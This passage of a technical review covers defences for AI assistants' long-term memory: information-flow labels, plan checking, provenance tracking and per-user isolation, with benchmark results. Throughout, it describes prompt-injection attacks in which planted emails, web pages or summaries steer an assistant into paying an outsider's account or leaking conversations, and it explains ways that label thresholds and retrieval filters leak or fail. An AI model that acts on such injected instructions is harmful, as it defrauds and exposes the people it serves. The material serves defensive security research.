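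The attacks' success rates varied with the content and order of the memories, but did not decline steadily as the number of intervening sessions increased from zero to 100.

Each figure comes from 20 trials, and no successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the two-label rule than the absence of successes in its trials. The other defences have no such proof, and the length limit is the weakest because a harmful instruction can be short.

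One attack in 20 succeeded against Gemini even when the assistant had no memory, presumably because the outsider's email was still in the inbox and the assistant read it again. A defence that controls only what enters memory can't prevent this, but the two-label rule can, because reading the inbox taints the session whether or not memory is involved.

### What the two-label rule prevents users from doing

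To measure the cost, Piet and colleagues divided ordinary use into seven types of task. These are the percentages that Gemini completed when its memory consisted of text chunks:

| Task | No defence | Only user's messages | No saving after inbox | 80-character limit | Two-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall it after a very long history | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
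| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95 | 25 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Recall details from a session that read the inbox | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Reply to an email in words the user dictates | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reply using details from an inbox session | 95 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Reply using details from other sessions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Under the two-label rule, the assistant can remember everything but can't reply to an email it has just read. It can't even send a reply that Asha dictates, such as "Sounds good, see you at 4pm", because the rule doesn't distinguish her words from the model's. She can still send the reply herself. The software could also ask her to approve each blocked message, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests cause fatigue, and a tired user may approve the outsider's message too.

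The completion rate in the last row is puzzling because it did not change with any of the four kinds of memory. These tasks are supposed to involve reading an email and replying with details from an earlier, trusted session, so the rule should block them, as Piet and colleagues predicted. If the test tasks did not require the assistant to read the inbox first, the table understates how much the rule reduces task completion for people who use the assistant mainly to answer email.

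The average completion rate depends heavily on the user. Under illustrative weights that Piet and colleagues propose for different kinds of use, the two-label rule completes about 90 per cent of tasks for someone who mainly asks the assistant to recall things, but about 72 per cent for someone who mainly handles email. Saving only the user's messages completes about 87 and 90 per cent respectively, although one attack in 20 succeeded against that defence. A firm whose assistant never needs to send email loses very little by choosing the two-label rule.

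The drawbacks could grow with long use. An assistant with an explicit list of notes loads the whole list at every turn, so a single tainted note would taint every later session until someone removed it. The researchers tested each type of task in its own suite, so the results may not reflect the taint that accumulates over months of mixed use.

### Checking a complete plan before it runs

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tracks labels more precisely by having a planning model write the whole plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model process some text, show something to the user, choose between branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. Software then calculates the secrecy and trust labels of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if a step would break a tool's policy. The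 planning model cannot retry, because it could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until the software accepted it.

A written plan also makes Denning's solution to implicit flows possible because the plan has visible branches, which a language model lacks. If a plan uses an HR file to choose between two actions, the checker applies the file's label to every step in both branches, including the steps that never run.

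The software saves each result as a value, a label and a description. When Asha makes her next request, the planner receives the description but not the value. A retrieval step can load the value, with its original label, while the plan runs.

Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that a user asks the assistant to fetch on Monday and pay on Tuesday. The outsider who sent it may have chosen the account number. On Tuesday, the planner can write "retrieve the invoice, then pay the account it names" without seeing any instruction hidden in the document. The payment tool requires trusted input and the account number is untrusted, so the checker rejects the plan, even if the invoice is genuine.

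To test this, they turned AgentDojo's 97 tasks into AgentDojo-MQ, where each task is a conversation of two to five requests and later requests depend on earlier results. They ran 949 attacks on each version of the system, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| Test | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, single request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
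| AgentDojo, single request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly every attack, so the labels stopped few more. On single requests they prevented four successful attacks, all in one banking task, where outside text had led to three unauthorised transfers and a changed password. The remaining 0.2 per cent on AgentDojo-MQ is two runs in which the checker rejected the plan but the benchmark still recorded a success.

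Label checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks while preventing only a handful of attacks. This comparison may understate the labels' benefit, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single requests and, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, only weakly test whether something stored in one request can do harm in a later one. When they let the planner see stored values, which should make such attacks easier, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. Attacks designed for persistent memory, like those Piet and colleagues used, would be a better test.

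Hiding stored values did not prevent the planner from using them. When a needed earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 95.4 per cent of the time without label checks and 89.9 per cent with them. Including cases where the earlier request had failed to store anything lowered the rates to 80.1 and 73.4 per cent. The main drawback was rejected plans, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the runs with label checks on AgentDojo-MQ. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting a separate trust requirement for each argument of a tool, or letting software raise a value's trust after an explicit check. For example, Asha might confirm the account number against a record the firm already holds.

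### What the descriptions can reveal

The planner's isolation depends on the descriptions being harmless. Each one gives a stored result's structure and meaning, and the purpose of the step that produced it. The earlier planner wrote the meaning and purpose before any tool ran, so they can't contain text from an email the assistant hadn't yet opened. This makes them much safer than a summary written afterwards.

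The planner's descriptions of results can contain secrets from the user's request. If a user asks for "the lease on the Leeds office we are closing in March", the planner may describe the result as "lease for the Leeds office, which closes in March". The software shows that description to later planners without a label. Any text a planner writes into a new plan takes the label assigned to the user's requests. If the firm has labelled requests as public, the closure date could therefore go into an outgoing email and pass every check. The label for requests has to be strict enough for the most confidential thing a user might type.

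Descriptions can also carry text from an untrusted tool. In SPA's main mode, the planner reads the names and descriptions of the installed tools, so the supplier of a malicious tool could try to influence what the planner writes about that tool's results. An alternative mode hides this information by having a model invent the tools it needs from the request alone, then matching them to real ones. About three quarters of runs in that mode failed at the matching stage, and the mode completed only 9.7 per cent of AgentDojo-MQ tasks with label checks on.

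Even a blank description would reveal that a result exists. SPA stops a request if a tool returns data in the wrong format, and it stores results only after a plan finishes. An outsider who can make a tool fail can therefore control whether an entry appears in the next planner's list. This conveys very little information and is unlikely to be worth an attacker's trouble, but it means stored values aren't completely isolated from later planning.

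### One label per session or one per entry

The two-label rule labels every entry according to the session as a whole, not the entry's own content. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, argue that session-wide labels make most memory unusable. In their example, a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). The join of these labels is untrusted and secret, so even a note that the user likes short reports would be labeled untrusted and secret.

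Labeling each entry when it is written, as Piet and colleagues do, reduces the problem a little. If the assistant saves Asha's preference before opening the web page, the note stays untainted. But the label then depends more on the order of events than on the content, so the same note would be tainted if Asha mentioned her preference five minutes later, after the assistant had opened the page.

AgentKernel, a proposed operating system for agents, would label each entry according to its own sources. It would divide the conversation into segments of known origin, extract possible memories and identify the segments that support each one. It would then search for the least restrictive label under which the memory is still supported. The user's own words are enough to support the note about short reports, so that note would stay trusted and public. If several labels would work and none is less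 restrictive than the others, the software would keep all of them.

Zou and colleagues accept that this is less secure than a session-wide label. If an attacker blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, the software may identify the wrong sources and choose too weak a label. To contain the damage, they rely on separate limits on what tools can do. They defend the trade-off on design grounds and do not measure how often the labels would be wrong.

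A segment can also influence an entry without supporting it. Suppose Asha complains about slow approvals, and a supplier's web page in the same session recommends paying invoices automatically. The assistant saves "Asha wants faster approvals". Her own words fully support the note, but the model might not have saved it without the web page. If so, information has flowed from the page into memory by Denning's definition, even though the note would carry a trusted label. The software could reduce this risk by extracting the note again from Asha's words alone. Costa and colleagues describe a similar method, developed by Siddiqui and colleagues, that regenerates a model's answer from only the messages that mattered to it.

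SPA also labels each result separately, but it doesn't have to guess the sources because the plan names the inputs to every step and the conditions under which the step runs. The checker can therefore calculate the label exactly from those inputs and the tools' policies. The disadvantage is that the assistant must decide what to do before it has read anything.

Precise labels on entries are of limited use if retrieval merges them again. Suppose 10 per cent of an assistant's stored chunks are tainted and each search returns eight chunks regardless of label. If each chunk has the same independent chance of being tainted, the chance that all eight are untainted is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. If a quarter of the chunks are tainted, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Under the two-label rule, the assistant would then lose the ability to send email in most sessions, even if the software had labelled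 every chunk correctly.

The software could exclude tainted chunks before searching whenever Asha wants to send something, but the assistant would then have to work without them. It could also keep tainted text in variables, as FIDES does with tool results. Asha could then ask the assistant to forward a stored message without tainting the session, but the session would take on the message's label if the model had to read the message to choose a recipient.

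## Labels on memories the model has rewritten

Software can copy a label along with a stored chunk of text. Summaries and other derived entries are harder to label because the model rewrites what it has read and the software saves the result as the assistant's own note.

Suppose Asha asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and it reads six of the firm's documents and one supplier's web page. The page gives a new account number for payments. At the end of the session, the assistant saves the note "Supplier invoices go to the account ending in 4471". A month later, Asha asks it to pay an invoice. The assistant retrieves the note and sends the money to that account, which belongs to an outsider.

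*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a vulnerability in the ChatGPT app for macOS that allowed a similar attack. Instructions in an untrusted document or website could enter the app's memories. From then on, the app would send the user's conversations to the attacker's server inside the web address of an invisible image.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a slower attack, in which the harmful instruction never enters memory from outside. The attacker plants a document whose names and framing will influence a summary. The assistant summarises it, then summarises its own summaries in later sessions. Eventually an unrelated request retrieves the latest summary, which leads the assistant to take a harmful action.

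### Why the note doesn't reveal its source

Software could compare the note with everything the assistant has read, but a summary may share no phrase with its source. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note as an analyst would and include it in a report. The report discloses the patient's cancer treatment without quoting the patient note. Even a match wouldn't prove that the text came from that source, because Asha might have typed the same account number herself.

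Digital signatures don't help much. A signature proves that the holder of a particular key wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. The assistant wrote the note about the account, so the note's signature is valid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise points out that signing documentation establishes its origin but not its safety or correctness.

Recording a note's author fails for the same reason. When Ouyang and Hou had an assistant summarise an outside vendor's document and save the summary under the user's identity, a system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted and had no record of the document. The software has to record a note's sources when the model writes it, because they can't be recovered from the note later.

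### What the join costs

The safe choice is to label the note with the join of the labels on everything in the context window, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that this is all anyone can currently assume about a model's output. But the paper warns of "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label.

This can happen quickly. When one stored entry in ten is tainted, a search that returns eight entries is more likely than not to include a tainted one. If the assistant saves a summary of each search and then summarises those summaries eight at a time, 99.9 per cent of the second batch will be tainted. Confidentiality labels accumulate in the same way, so Asha would soon be the only person allowed to read most of the firm's notes.

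### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model on all the documents, C, to get an answer, y.
2. Compute the join of the documents' labels, then consider each less restrictive label. For each one, take the set S of documents that the label permits.
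3. Measure how well the model predicts the original answer y from S alone. Accept the label if perplexity(y | S) − perplexity(y | C) ≤ λ, where λ is a tolerance set in advance, and then try labels that are less restrictive still.
4. Choose one of the least restrictive labels accepted. There may be several, because labels such as {Finance} and {HR} have no order between them.
5. Run the model again on only the documents that the chosen label permits, and return the new answer with that label.

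In Asha's session, the software would test whether the six trusted documents were enough to predict the note. If they were, the assistant would write the note again without the web page, and the new note would be trusted.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and compared it with asking the model which documents it had used. In one test, each question came with 14 documents of invented personal details, giving 16,384 possible labels, and the software had to find every smallest sufficient set of documents. The other tests used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, and conversations in which an assistant searched the web, email or a calendar. The table shows how often each method found the right labels, with the smaller model's result first.

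| Test | Measuring influence | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details, all questions | 86% / 86% | 2% / 13% |
| News, 647 questions where a less restrictive label was possible | 57% / 39% | – |
| Assistant, 20 conversations where a less restrictive label was possible | 85% / 95% | 45% / 80% |

The results depended heavily on λ, and the best value was higher for news than for personal details. A company would have to choose λ without knowing the right labels for its own material. If each document has its own label, the number of model runs can also grow exponentially with the number of documents, although a system with only two labels, trusted and untrusted, needs few runs.

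When a less restrictive label was justified in the assistant test, the rewritten answer was about as close to the reference answer as the original answer was. When it wasn't justified, similarity fell by about 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale because the model no longer had the information it needed.

### Low influence doesn't mean no flow

Perplexity averages over a whole answer, so a document can supply the one word that matters and still seem unimportant. Suppose the assistant writes a 50-token note with a perplexity of 1.25, and the only confidential token in it is "Leeds". The model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 with the HR file and 0.001 without it, while every other token stays equally likely. Removing the file multiplies the perplexity by 900^(1/50), or about 1.15, which raises it to 1.43. This increase of 0.18 is below the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their assistant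 test, so the software would treat the HR file as unnecessary even though the file supplied the confidential token.

If the software kept the original note and only relaxed its label, Ben could read about Leeds. The last step of the procedure prevents this by having the model write the new note without the HR file, so it could mention Leeds only by guessing or by finding it in a permitted document. Withholding the file protects this information even if the measurement is wrong or a malicious document has manipulated it. However, Siddiqui and colleagues assume that the documents' own labels are correct.

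Information can still flow through the label itself, because the software still uses all the documents to choose it. Suppose the assistant writes a note about office leases. If the HR file is irrelevant to the leases, the software accepts a public label and Ben can read the note. If the file shows that one lease will end, the note may keep the HR label, and Ben won't see it. He could learn something from the note's absence, as he could when a label changed on a project plan. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also affect the choice by adding distracting material that stops the software from finding a less restrictive label.

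The firm could avoid this by using secure multi-execution, an older technique that Siddiqui and colleagues compare with their own method. It runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data that level may see, so the firm wouldn't have to measure influence. The assistant would always write one memory note from the public documents and another from everything, and Ben would get the public note whatever the HR files contained. This requires an extra model run and an extra entry for each label, but no tolerance. It seems the better choice for a firm with only a few labels.

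The procedure also lets users raise the trust level of a fact. If Asha confirms the account number in her own words, the assistant can write the note from her message and leave out the supplier's page.

### Tracing influence after the event

Cai, Wen and Tang built NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished session to work out which outside sources influenced which actions. They distinguish three kinds of flow.

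- *Explicit content propagation*: the source's content reaches the action, possibly in different words. The report on the patient is an example.
- *Implicit control influence*: the source changes what the agent does, but none of its content appears in the action. In one test, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its research to an outside address when it would normally have run some code.
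- *Asynchronous provenance reuse*: the source and the action belong to different sessions, or a memory store separates them. The note about the supplier's account is an example.

To connect sessions, NeuroTaint builds a graph in which each tool call is a node and the links carry taint labels. When the agent saves an entry, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it and writes the graph to disk. When a later session retrieves the entry, NeuroTaint restores the labels but doesn't decide at that point whether the entry has done any harm.

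The decision comes when the agent takes an action the company has listed as sensitive, such as sending an email. The software collects every source with a recorded route to that action and checks whether the action contains content from each one. It looks first for a unique marker it planted in the source, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning in the whole document and in smaller pieces of it.

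If none of these checks finds anything, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a judge model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the judge answers no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. The judge only predicts what the agent would have done, and it estimates its own confidence score.

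The test also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss influence when sources agree. If two outside pages each persuade the assistant to approve invoices automatically, it might still do so when either one is replaced, and the test would then wrongly indicate that neither page had influenced it.

### How well NeuroTaint detects influence

Cai, Wen and Tang built their own benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content was meant to influence a sensitive action. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, the system that tracks labels within a session. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows detected. These are some of the results by type of scenario:

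| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 detected | 5 detected |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 detected | 17 detected |
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 detected | 31 detected |
| No flow, though source and action both occur | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| No flow, but similar subject matter | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

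The overall comparison overstates NeuroTaint's advantage over FIDES. A program that raised an alarm in every scenario would be right half the time and miss nothing, which gives an F1 of 0.667, well above that of FIDES. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it wasn't working properly with them. Its designers built it to block actions under a policy, but the comparison used it to classify finished sessions. The systems scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks for judging whether an agent's behaviour was unsafe.

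The result for flows between sessions is more informative, because a system that discards its labels at the end of a session can't be expected to find those flows. NeuroTaint's weakness is that it raised a false alarm every time the subject matter was similar but there was no flow. Only 7 per cent of the scenarios without a flow were of this kind. If half of them had been, with the same error rates, only about 65 per cent of its alarms would have been correct, compared with 92 per cent in the benchmark. This matters a good deal for memory, because the firm's notes about budgets and suppliers will often resemble one another.

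NeuroTaint also works after the event, so Asha could use it to learn why the payment went to the wrong account, but not to stop the payment. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, and a company can add to the list of sensitive actions. The company could therefore add saving a note to that list and audit each day's notes before later sessions use them.

### Signed entries with weighted parents

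Ouyang and Hou object that NeuroTaint doesn't protect the labels themselves, so someone who can write to the memory store could change them. In their system, MemLineage, each entry contains its text, its author, a trust level and a list of parents, the earlier entries that may have influenced it. A signature covers all of these, so changing a label invalidates the signature. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the entry.

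The trust levels run from 0 (trusted) through 1 (derived from trusted content) and 2 (derived from untrusted content) to 3 (external). A new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

When the assistant tries to use a sensitive tool, software outside the model checks the levels of the memories behind the request and can block it.

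Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of entries in which every link's weight exceeds the threshold τ. If an entry is at level 2 or 3 and the weight of its link to the next entry exceeds τ, the next entry must also be at level 2 or 3. The theorem doesn't cover a chain with even one link at or below τ. If none of a new entry's links to its parents exceeds τ, the software marks the entry as trusted.

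They propose three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, which makes the new entry as untrusted as its least trusted parent and is in effect the join. Another has a judge model score each parent. The third uses the model's internal attention values, which they leave for later work.

The main test used scripted attacks:

| Defence | Forged entry from an outsider | Poisoned entry under the agent's key | Entry the agent derived from outside content |
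|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

These results come from a deterministic test harness with no language model. Each cell shows that the software follows its rules on a fixed sequence of inputs. MemLineage also gave every parent a weight of 1 in these tests, so the table supports saving the join with each entry but provides no evidence that weights from a judge would be safe.

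Ouyang and Hou ran a smaller test with real models, in which an assistant summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it, but with so few trials, these results are compatible with true rates of up to 16 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini.

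Even the simplest weights can miss a source because, by default, the software takes a new entry's parents from the assistant's most recent search. If the assistant searches twice before writing a note, text from the earlier search may still be in the context window without being listed among the note's parents. The firm would have to record everything in the window to get the true join.

### How a threshold loses a long chain

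Weights from a judge are meant to reduce the number of entries marked as untrusted. To test the risk, Ouyang and Hou scripted a judge whose scores fall with each rewriting. The weight of the link at step K is

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

| Step | Weight | Label kept at τ = 0.1? | Label kept at τ = 0.3? | Label kept at τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
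| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. The fifth note then counts as trusted, and so does anything the assistant derives from it alone. A threshold of 0.1 would delay the loss until the eighth rewriting, when the weight is about 0.07. On this schedule, the label is eventually lost at any threshold above zero. A test with a single rewriting would miss the problem, because even a threshold of 0.5 would still keep the label.

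The schedule is an assumption, however. The judge scores each note only against its immediate parent, so it isn't obvious why its confidence should be lower for the fifth summary than for the first. If every summary stays close to the one before it, every weight might be 0.9, and the label would survive at all three thresholds.

Notes with many sources may be a more common problem. Suppose the assistant writes a weekly digest from ten untrusted entries and the judge gives each a weight of 0.2. No weight exceeds the 0.3 threshold, so the software marks the digest as trusted even though all its sources are untrusted. Ouyang and Hou tested a related case with the same threshold, and the attack succeeded when one untrusted source had a weight of 0.2 and trusted sources had higher weights. An outsider might also plant text that causes the judge to assign low weights. Ouyang and Hou try to prevent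 this by passing the text to the judge only as data, but they accept that some risk remains.

They call τ the declassification threshold, and every link below it does relax a label without anyone deciding that the entry deserves it. For confidentiality this would be especially dangerous, since a weak link can still carry the name of the office that is closing. (MemLineage itself protects only integrity.)

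A stricter setting spreads taint along any link with a positive weight and blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents. It stopped the researchers' scripted attacks, but it also blocked an ordinary reminder that a user had saved directly, because the reminder had no recorded parents.

A more promising idea in MemLineage is to keep the strict label on the note and check each detail of an action separately. A rule might require the account number in a payment to come from a trusted bill. If the number came from the tainted note, the software could replace it with the one on the bill, or refuse the payment if there was no bill. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted text, the assistant completed none under a rule that blocked every action in a tainted context. It completed nine when the software checked individual details instead, and all 13 of the attacker's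 values were still blocked. This method would need reliable labels on the firm's bills and contact lists, and a tainted note could still lead the assistant to pay a genuine bill too early.

### Cleaning text before the model summarises it

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the same conversation twice to measure influence through rewritten memory. They studied hostile language rather than security labels, but their experiment directly tests whether a harmless-looking summary can still affect what a model does.

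In the experiment, a chain of agents replied to 200 political posts from Reddit. The first agent was hostile in one version and constructive in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions, and a model kept a running summary of fewer than 80 words for them. A classifier scored all the text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold.

With GPT-4o mini, every summary scored below 0.5, so a filter with that threshold would have passed them all. Later replies still averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one, a gap of 0.140. Some of the gap arose because the agents could also see the message they were answering. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097.

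The researchers then compared cleaning at different points:

| What the software cleaned | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.140 |
| The finished summary | 0.086 |
| Each message, before storing and summarising it | 0.0006 |

Cleaning messages before summarising them worked far better than filtering the finished summaries, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The software rewrote a summary only if it scored above 0.5, and no summary did when the messages had not been cleaned, so it is unclear what the filter changed. Cleaning the messages also removed hostile text that the next agent would otherwise have read directly. The experiment therefore shows that a filter on finished summaries can miss harmful influence, but not that rewriting every summary would fail.

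The results for Llama-3.1-8B were more mixed. Its gap was only 0.015 without cleaning, and cleaning the summaries reduced it slightly more than cleaning the messages did, to 0.003 compared with 0.005. But cleaning the messages was clearly better at limiting the average rise in toxicity across all later replies. That rise was 0.130 without cleaning, 0.081 with the summaries cleaned, and 0.031 with the messages cleaned. Cleaning both the summaries and the messages reduced the gap and the average rise more than cleaning either alone.

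The equivalent of cleaning first, for labels, is to remove restricted or untrusted text before the model writes the note, as Siddiqui and colleagues do when they run the model again. This is stricter than the cleaning that Wang and colleagues tested, because it removes everything with the wrong label, whether or not a classifier flags it. The assistant would lose whatever was useful on the supplier's page, unless the firm kept a second, tainted note for tasks that don't involve payments.

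## Keeping different people's memories apart

A tainted note can lead Asha's assistant to pay the wrong account. If she shares the assistant with Ben and Carla, even an accurate note can do harm by reaching a colleague who isn't allowed to read it. The firm could give each person a separate memory store, keep one store and filter what each person can see, or have the assistant write summaries that several people share. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that current software for groups of agents either shares all memory or gives each agent a store that no other agent can read.

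### When nothing separates the users

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measured what one user can extract from an agent's memory when all users share it. It tested an attack called MEXTRA on two agents, one that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records and one that shops online. Each agent saves users' requests with its solutions, and when a new request arrives, it retrieves the most similar past requests as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only type requests and tries to make the agent output the examples it has just retrieved.

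Each agent had 200 stored requests and faced 30 attacks. The attacker recovered 50 requests from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents' searches had retrieved only 55 and 27 different requests, respectively, so the attacker obtained nearly everything that reached the model. The other stored requests stayed private mainly because the searches kept returning the same entries.

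That protection depends on settings that developers usually choose for other reasons. The medical agent ranked past requests by how many characters differed from the new one. When the researchers made it rank them by meaning, using a small embedding model, attackers recovered 20 requests instead of 50. Enlarging its store from 50 to 500 requests raised the number recovered from 31 to 59, although the share fell from 62 to 12 per cent. On the shopping agent, 50 attacks retrieved 84 different requests when the attacker had worked out how the search ranked entries, compared with 35 without that knowledge.

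Neither agent separated its users by account or session. According to the paper, doing so would probably limit the attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which any one of three measures blocked this kind of leak: keeping separate stores, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the retrieved text.

### Separate stores

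If each person has a separate store, a search for Ben covers only his own entries and can't return any of Asha's, however he words his question. But the firm must check what actually separates one person's memories from another's in its software. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, a page of product documentation, warns that a session identifier organises records but doesn't make a conversation private from another caller with access to the same storage. In Neo4j's hosted service, the boundary is the workspace, so giving Asha and Ben different session identifiers within one workspace wouldn't separate their memories.

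Separating users' memories also doesn't control where a person's own memories go. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each user's memory to an identifier that other users can't access. But it shows that memories can still leave through a third-party tool the assistant calls.

Keeping memories separate prevents colleagues from benefiting from one another's experience. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with simulated users who repeatedly gave agents tasks such as programming and spreadsheet work. By the third round, agents passed 72.0 per cent of tasks with no memory, 80.4 per cent with a private memory for each user, and 85.5 per cent with one memory shared by all users.

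### One store, filtered by reader

A single store can hold entries for everyone if software filters out the ones a reader may not see. *MAP-Graph* (2026) applies this filter first and then ranks only what remains. It lets a reader see a derived entry only if they may see all of its sources, which is the join of the sources' labels expressed as a set of permitted readers. *AIM* (2026) also uses a fixed rule to enforce privacy in the retrieval index, but the rule protects only entries that the system has classified as private.

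Some designs search memory first and then filter out the entries that the reader may not see. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They call retrieval sound if it returns only entries that the reader may see. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses a similar test, measuring the share of probes that return at least one unauthorised piece of text. A design that searches first can pass both tests and still leak information, because restricted entries take up places in the results before they are filtered out.

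Ben could exploit this. Suppose each search finds the eight closest entries. He saves eight notes, each worded less like "the Leeds office will close" than the last, then searches for that phrase. If the only results he sees are his five closest notes, three entries he can't read must be closer to the phrase than his sixth note. He has learned that someone is writing about the closure.

Filtering first prevents this, but the ranking may still use statistics from the whole store. Keyword search commonly gives rare words more weight, for example by weighting a word that appears in n of N entries by ln(N/n). Suppose Ben searches for "Leeds lease" in a store of 140 entries, all of which he may read. Two mention Leeds and ten mention a lease, so the weights are 4.2 and 2.6, and an entry about Leeds comes first. HR then adds 20 entries that Ben may not read, all of which mention Leeds. If the software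 counts words across all 160 entries, the weight of "Leeds" falls to 2.0 while that of "lease" rises to 2.8, and an entry about a lease comes first. HR's entries have changed the order of Ben's results even though the filter hides them from him.

Indexes can cause the same problem. Software that searches a large store often groups or links similar entries beforehand so that it can compare a question with only some of them. If it builds those groups from everyone's entries, HR's entries can affect which of Ben's entries the search finds, much as they affected the choice of adapter through the clustered gate. A safer design keeps a separate index and separate word counts for each label, searches only the indexes a reader may use, and merges the results. The firm would need four indexes, for public, Finance, HR, and combined Finance and HR entries.

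Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent entries' meanings, should carry the same labels as the text they are computed from. Suppose Ben obtains the embedding of a note about a colleague's salary band and can use the same embedding model. If there are ten possible bands, he can write a version of the note for each, compute the embeddings, and see which is closest to the one he obtained. Researchers have also trained models that reconstruct text from embeddings without such guesses.

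A search filter also doesn't protect entries from being read in other ways. Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, and found that it kept different customers' data apart on every access route. But an agent that requested an entry directly by its identifier could get one meant for a different agent or group belonging to the same customer. The operator fixed this during the study.

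Even a complete filter relies on correct permissions. Bhatt and colleagues cite a November 2024 news report that Microsoft Copilot customers had discovered it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Overly broad access lists matter more with an assistant, because it finds files that employees could already open but would never have looked for.

### Summaries that several people share

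Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of a research group's assistant that learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the assistant draws on the playbook and reveals unpublished work. Bhattarai and Vu propose that software outside the model should block writes by default to memory that other users can read, and should log every exception as an explicit declassification. They set a target of no leakage between users but report no tests.

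Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a system with a private tier for each user and a shared tier. It records which agents helped to create each entry and which resources, such as databases, they used. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read entry m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(m) and R(m) are the agents and resources that contributed to the entry, A(u, t) is the set of agents the user may currently use, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the agent may currently open. If an entry came from both Finance and HR databases, an agent restricted to Finance can't read it. The system checks current permissions at every read, so a permission change takes effect without anyone relabelling the entry.

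The formula doesn't check which user contributed an entry, so the private tier needs a separate ownership check. It also misses secrets that people type. Suppose Asha mentions the Leeds closure to an agent that Ben can also use, and it opens no database. The resulting entry has an empty list of resources, so if the system puts it in the shared tier, Ben's agent may read it. The rules for writing entries can redact such details or keep the entry private, but a person or model must first recognise the secret. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their use of language models can occasionally cause policy breaches.

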